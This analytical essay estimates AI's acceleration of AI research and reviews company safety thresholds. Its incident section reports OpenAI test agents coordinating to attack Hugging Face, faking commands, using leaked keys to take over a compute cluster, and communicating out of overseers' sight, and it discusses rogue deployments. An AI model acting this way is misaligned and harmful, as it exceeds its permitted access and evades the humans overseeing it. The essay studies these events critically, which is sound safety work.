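The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that progresses twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power offset the increasing difficulty. The number of researchers is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep the pace doubled. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months at that pace is perhaps a factor of ten.

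Cotra compares tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is a larger gain than giving every researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows the first two steps for different estimates of the overall pace, assuming that training compute accounted for half of past progress. The last column also assumes that computing power for experiments grew to twice what its old trend would have given.

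| Overall pace, compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed | Labour uplift needed with twice the experimental computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3 times as fast | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 times as fast | 25 | 12.5 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace therefore becomes about 1.3 to 25 for labour, even before the last step. Ten is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence does not establish it to within a factor of two, and Cotra acknowledges that substantially more or less is plausible.

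Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which agrees well with Cotra's estimate. This is weaker support than it looks, because people have judged their own speed-up badly before. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 is much lower, but it uses data from the spring and counts only the benefit of coding agents. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's result when it includes all developers, so the two estimates of labour uplift roughly correspond to two readings of the same index.

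### Shorter horizons on real work

Ramez Naam's objection starts from OpenAI's records of delegated tasks and similar figures that Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam compares the length of the tasks that agents complete in these data with the time horizon that benchmark scores predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam's figures imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

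Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. If that is right, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend to month- or year-long projects are badly misleading about real research.

Naam's essay responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor measure. Naam predicts horizons by converting index scores into task lengths, not by using METR's measurements. The conversion must add some error, but it probably doesn't cause the gap. METR's tests put the 50% horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If the 80% horizon is an eighth of that, it is five hours, still about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

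Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain why the gap looks much larger, 133-fold at OpenAI, when Naam uses the benchmark horizon of the leading models. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, which Naam calculates for matching models. This possibility also limits what the comparison can show about METR's assessment, because Anthropic has not published comparable records, which Naam criticises.

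The objection about impossible tasks is a strong one, because even a modest share of them makes an 80% success rate much harder to reach. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On one of METR's shallower success curves, an agent achieves 94% only on tasks an eighth as long as those on which it achieves 80%. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%.

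Impossible tasks should have much less effect at 50% success, where the same 15% would shorten the horizon by a factor of only about 1.7. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably two to three hours, still less than a tenth of a working week. Impossible tasks may therefore explain a good part of the gap at 80%, but a large gap would remain without them.

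Most of the rest probably comes from how people delegate. METR writes its instructions so that a stranger can follow them, while a researcher who hands a task to an agent often leaves things out and expects to answer questions. A task that needed even one clarification does not count as a success in a measure of unassisted work. Real work also has standards that no program checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

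Naam's evidence counts strongly against the idea that agents will soon do research alone, but much less against the idea that they speed up research. A person who checks an agent's work every 15 minutes can still get much more done than a person without one, especially when running several agents. Agents can therefore speed up research a lot even if their horizons on real work are short, but only if people have enough time to supervise them.

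### A switch, a slope or an accelerating slope

A switch would appear in these records as a long period in which AI added almost nothing, followed by a sudden change. The closest match is Claude's share of research, which rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Anthropic's code output per contributor rose more gradually, to 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. OpenAI's agents were already completing nearly a quarter of their two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

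Benchmark scores can look like a switch if you plot only the models that Anthropic released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public data fit a single step at the first Mythos model with no change in pace before or after. Adding the models that Anthropic kept for internal use makes that story untenable, since progress continued at the faster rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

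The slope has clearly become steeper, at least at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks. It is harder to say whether it is still getting steeper, because METR compares one average from before October 2025 with another from after it. A one-time boost that doubled the pace and then stopped growing would give the same result as the first year of a pace that doubles every year. The estimates have risen from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9 in METR's assessment, but they don't measure two different periods, and the later one is higher mostly because it includes more models.

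The longer history gives some reason to expect further acceleration. Epoch AI found an acceleration that began around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of at least part of that earlier increase. The first acceleration appears to have come from a new way of training, and the second appears to come increasingly from AI's own contribution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

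Forecasts of Claude's share of research depend heavily on the assumed growth curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead about half of Anthropic's research in February 2027. If the odds keep multiplying as they did between February and August, it will lead more than 90% by the same date. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027. Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right, but a third, made in the same way in early 2027, would nearly settle it.

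## Agents working without people: incidents and deployments

Company records mostly cover work that people delegate and check, but in several cases from 2026, agents worked for days with little or no direction. One well-documented case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, because people write up intrusions and breakthroughs but not the thousands of uneventful runs. It also can't show that an ability appeared suddenly unless someone had given weaker models the same opportunity.

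### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. From the evening of 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared system. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part in the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped, including every coordinator METR identified, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

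Nobody had told the agents to contact each other or to attack anyone. OpenAI had supplied the models, the computers, the goal and, in many cases, an impossible task. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had solved. The agents also ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public models. In later tests, using the normal ChatGPT set-up reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure, sometimes by a hundredfold or more.

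Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task without breaking into Hugging Face, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. In an invented example, an attack has three obstacles, and any one agent has a 0.5% chance of getting past each. An agent working alone gets past all three about once in eight million attempts. If 700 agents try independently and share every success, they get past all three 91% of the time. Sharing results can therefore make a very rare success likely without any change in individual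 skill, an effect that tests running agents one at a time would miss.

The attack still fell well short of autonomous replication. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and most of their activity ended when their runs did. But 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes how agents in a separate test, which had not joined the attack, found access keys the group had left behind and took control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The takeover finally set off the company's alarm on 19 July.

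### Was there any warning?

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the three investigators, recalls expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately and stolen answers. The number of agents, the amount of messaging and the agents' real aim were all surprises. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent that edited a test or found an answer file. Cotra now thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company.

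METR studied internal agents at four companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* explains that the agents could not have made such a deployment robust against a serious investigation.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new, and OpenAI's timeline supports this. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed both kinds of activity by late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Unauthorised communication had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the main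 model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The behaviour had therefore built up over at least two months, and the attack looked sudden largely because few people had seen or understood the earlier signs.

It is much harder to say how common such behaviour is, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined in. That rate is little help in estimating how common the behaviour is, because the agents were all responding to the same messages and so are closer to one event than to 533 independent ones.

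The investigation had other limits. METR could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum post of the report, questioned whether an inquiry on these terms counts as independent. The objection is reasonable, but the basic facts are fairly secure because OpenAI had good reason to dispute them and still published much the same account.

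### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Two months later, OpenAI deliberately set thousands of communicating agents to work on mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into a form a computer could check.

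OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what people contributed to a proof that agents found. Staff chose the problems, which included every unsolved Millennium Prize problem (famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize). They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used an AI tool to collect each group's best ideas, which they passed on to the other groups.

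The agents also built on human mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023 that a frictionless fluid can reach infinite speed under a force that isn't smooth. The main difficulty left was making the force smooth. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on these problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denies this.

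It is unclear whether this ability appeared suddenly. OpenAI describes a "step change" in its internal model, which it had been training only since 28 August, but gives no scores to show how large the change was. Nobody could have predicted it by counting solved Millennium problems, although AI systems had been proving lesser results all summer.

The date also depended on people's decisions. OpenAI's staff began on 1 September because they had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the problems, and the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI reports no attempt on this scale with an earlier model, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from a better model and how much from running so many agents. The 88 hours are also not a time horizon. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years.

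### Sixty hours on a signature scheme

One person's contribution is clearer in a smaller case from July. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

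The researcher who supervised the agents knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and gave advice mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents read the literature, ran experiments and found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. One agent rejected the crucial idea too early and might never have noticed the mistake, but another pursued the idea, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked.

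For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. This limits how original the work was, though the experts who reviewed HAWK had the same tools and did not find the attack.

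Anthropic's second result needed more persistence from people. A researcher asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude first replied that this was impossible and later tried to switch to a different cipher. The researcher sent a few short messages that insisted on the original target and asked for something worth publishing. Claude then found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, though still far from practical. Without those messages, the agents would apparently have given up or changed the question. Claude found the attack in a week, but it took two researchers nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

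Anthropic says that in a single year language models went from failing to break the most basic ciphers to finding these weaknesses. That is very fast, but it doesn't show that the ability appeared in a sudden jump. Anthropic released a benchmark for this kind of work only alongside the results, so there were no earlier scores from which anyone could have predicted this.

### Paid freelance projects

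The Remote Labor Index has a series of scores. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

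| Model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first five scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the rest from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

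The final rise roughly continues the earlier trend, although it looks like a jump because Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as the next best model. The odds of success grew about sevenfold in the eight months before Fable 5's result. Five more months of growth at that rate would give a score of about 40%, almost exactly what Fable 5.2 achieved. On this view, the three models in between were below the trend and Fable 5.2 returned to it. The trend is rough, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the agents' set-up during this period. For example, it added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tend to overrate what they produce.

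The success rate also doesn't reflect some improvement. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but it was still too careless to pass as professional work.

The projects also cast doubt on using time horizons to predict which jobs AI can do. Models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Compounding errors must still matter within a project, but the kind of work evidently matters more.

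People still find the client, agree the job, write the brief and supply the files before the agent starts. People are also needed to judge the results. An automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges found. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, and a judge had to open the model to see that it was crude and misshapen.

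### Running a shop

An agent that runs a business has to find its own work, and its early decisions affect what it can afford later. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the agent let customers talk it into discounts and sold some goods below cost. Models have since improved so much that this loss is a poor guide to what current agents could do.

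Developers now also use Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, to test whether a model can manage money over a long period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports, in a correction, that the model did best at its "high" effort setting rather than the maximum, so more reasoning does not always improve results. Because the simulation can be repeated with each new model, it is more useful than a single real shop for distinguishing gradual improvement from a jump. But its suppliers and customers are simulated, whereas a real shop's customers keep looking for new ways to get a discount.

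## Threshold lines in company safety policies

In their safety policies, AI companies write down in advance which abilities would make them change what they do, whereas researchers usually decide what a test or an incident means after seeing the result. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first that September. At least twelve developers have published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

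In 2026 companies began to reach their thresholds for AI research, and those cases show how hard it is to tell when one has been reached.

### Lines for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets one threshold for automated research, which can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve, compared with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

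"Twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one year. In the policy's example, a developer's computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain is 81-fold (nine times nine) rather than 18-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

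Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two capability levels for AI development. The acceleration level applies once developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the framework gives no number for "substantially". The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

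The other two policies set their lines far apart. If the pace of progress doubled every year, a company would reach Anthropic's twofold line after one year and OpenAI's fivefold line after about two years and four months, plus the several months for which OpenAI requires the pace to last. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate in those months. That is right if "several" means seven, but if it means three, the figure is 15 months. OpenAI's framework does not specify the number.

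The consequences of crossing a line differ too.

| Line | What the company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects, test models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Meet a higher standard of security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
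| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Strengthen security, and make a documented case for safety before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The same, with exceptional security that it says the whole field must adopt |

Only OpenAI's Critical line automatically stops development. Anthropic promises to delay its work if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

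### Replication loses its line

Autonomous replication was more prominent in the early policies than it is now. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that could replicate and adapt would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt more testing and faster preparation, but no automatic change in safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the level of replication it first had in mind did not justify the stricter safeguards.

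The July 2026 policy has no threshold for replication. The nearest entry covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets, have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category in April 2025. Self-improvement became a category with thresholds, while replication and "long-range autonomy" (the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction) became research topics without thresholds. OpenAI defines replication as a danger only where it causes severe harm without relying on other abilities the company tracks. An agent that spread by breaking into servers, as Palisade's did, would therefore count mainly as a cybersecurity risk.

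Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy as a separate domain, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The April 2026 version has a lower-tier level for stealth and situational awareness instead. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

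So none of the three policies now has a threshold that a model would cross through the ability to replicate alone, although success in Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Leaving out such a threshold is defensible if replication is dangerous mainly in combination with hacking or sabotage, which the policies cover. But it means that no company has committed to announcing when a model can keep copies of itself running.

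### How Anthropic's research line moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in the same revision that demoted autonomous replication. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

The February 2026 rewrite also changed the role of thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic adopted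 the original policy.

Anthropic revised the research threshold again in April and July. Under the July revision, AI would not cross the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown in progress. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI restored it. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the pace might stay constant. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

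The acceleration part of the current research threshold is closer to a threshold in consequences than to one in task success. It depends on how fast a company's models are improving, which no test of a single model can measure. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for replication was based on what a model could do, so evaluators could test for it before release.

### From "very low" risk to a crossed line

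In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model.

METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not support it. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were coarse, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. For example, if AI made everyone at a company twice as productive, every employee could still truthfully answer that AI cannot replace even one colleague.

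METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by then it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field. This is good evidence, but most of it became available only after the model's release, too late to help Anthropic decide whether the release was safe.

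The public version of Anthropic's August report said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, while a private version put it just below two. Mowshowitz recalls that the late-September documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In a November review, METR concluded that the August report had understated the speed-up.

Then, in early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 6 November Cotra compared the policy's wording with METR's new estimate that progress had roughly doubled, and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

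Cotra and Anthropic therefore agree that the threshold has been met but disagree about whether the doubling has already happened. The policy allows Anthropic's reading, since it counts expected progress as well as observed progress, but it doesn't specify how far ahead the company may look. In August, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. If the company expected at that time that the pace would keep rising, it arguably met the threshold then.

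The dispute over how much of the speed-up is due to AI matters less for this threshold than for forecasting. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI labour, but that would not clearly put Anthropic back below the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

### Why nobody can name the day

It is hard to tell when a gradual rise crosses a threshold. Suppose the pace of AI progress rises steadily over two years to three times its old level. The pace reaches double the old level after 12 months. But progress varies too much from one model to the next to show the current pace, so the company averages over the previous year. That average reaches double only after 18 months, when the true pace is already 2.5 times the old one.

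Counting expected progress avoids this delay but makes the date depend on a forecast. The current pace is also uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and in the example, the pace takes about 20 months to rise from the bottom of that range to the top.

The disagreement over when the line was crossed is weak evidence that AI's contribution to research grew gradually. If the pace had tripled overnight, the yearly average would still have taken six months to double, and people could have spent those months arguing about whether the change was real. The example better shows that a line based on an average will lag behind both gradual and sudden changes.

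It is easier to tell when a model has crossed a line based on what it can do, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it had. The model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People can dispute what counts as well protected, but the evidence consists of particular attacks that either work or fail.

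OpenAI's High line for self-improvement is harder to apply. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's November assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to meet that line, and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not. Mowshowitz had expected the Astra rating and credited OpenAI for admitting it.

The reason for drawing the line between these two models is less obvious. By August, OpenAI's agents were already running for about three working days for every day of human work, though they still failed at many of their tasks. A company could reasonably have decided some months earlier or later that such agents were equal to one very good assistant per researcher.

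### When tests can no longer rule an ability out

Tests work best when a model is far below the threshold. A model that can't finish a one-hour programming task can't replace a research team, so one failed test is enough to rule that out. Once the model passes every test of that kind, evaluators lose their easiest evidence that it is safe, but they still don't know whether it has the other abilities the job requires. RepliBench's tests for autonomous replication have the same limitation.

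In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. In its current policy, the company concedes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

A fixed safety margin also lasts less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's original policy placed its warning tests a factor of six below the danger level, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. A developer would use up that margin in about ten months at the ninefold yearly growth in the policy's example, and in about five months at 81-fold growth. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluation could establish how large the margin should be. Google DeepMind still sets alert thresholds below its critical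 levels, and may lower them or test more often if progress is too fast for them.

Once tests stop being informative, companies fall back on judging their own progress. Google DeepMind says it may use information about how much AI is speeding up its own research, because no outside group is likely to try harder at this than Google does. This is sensible, since the acceleration happens inside the company, but it leaves outsiders very little to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower-tier levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The essay on OpenAI's red line similarly complains that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 documentation that no outside organisation had evaluated.

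Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only when the report has significant redactions and covers a model past the research threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed that threshold, though a trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

### The case for keeping lines

A line can be useful even if nothing special happens at it. The legal alcohol limit, for example, spares police from debating at the roadside how drunk is too drunk. Similarly, a company that sets a line in advance decides what would worry it before it has a valuable new model to release. Anthropic's twofold line has no special significance in the theory of self-improvement, but without it METR and Cotra would have had no standard for judging the company's claims. Lawmakers can also build on such lines. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's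 SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Capability thresholds have already changed what companies do. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

But the commitment holds only as long as the company leaves the policy alone. Constantin's title indicates that OpenAI was rewriting its framework while Astra was approaching the line. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February and reached the research threshold in November. Neither fact proves bad faith, since both companies had learned a great deal since they wrote the first versions, and Anthropic publishes a list of its changes. Still, a threshold does little to constrain a company that can change it while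 approaching it.

More thresholds, set closer together, would suit a gradual rise in capability better. Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and Google DeepMind introduced lower-tier levels in April 2026. If the requirements added at each threshold are less demanding, a company has less reason to dispute that it has crossed one. Extra thresholds would give little additional warning of a sudden jump, because a single model could cross several at once.

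Another remedy is independent measurement. The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes that the company halt development when an independent body finds that the 50% time horizon, as METR defines it, has passed two months. Two months is about 350 working hours, just over three doublings from a horizon of about 40 hours. At the pace METR reported in November, those doublings would take roughly 11 months.

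METR has few tasks near that length and estimates how long most of them take humans, so an independent evaluator would still have to use judgement near the threshold. However, the evaluator would not have its own model waiting for release.
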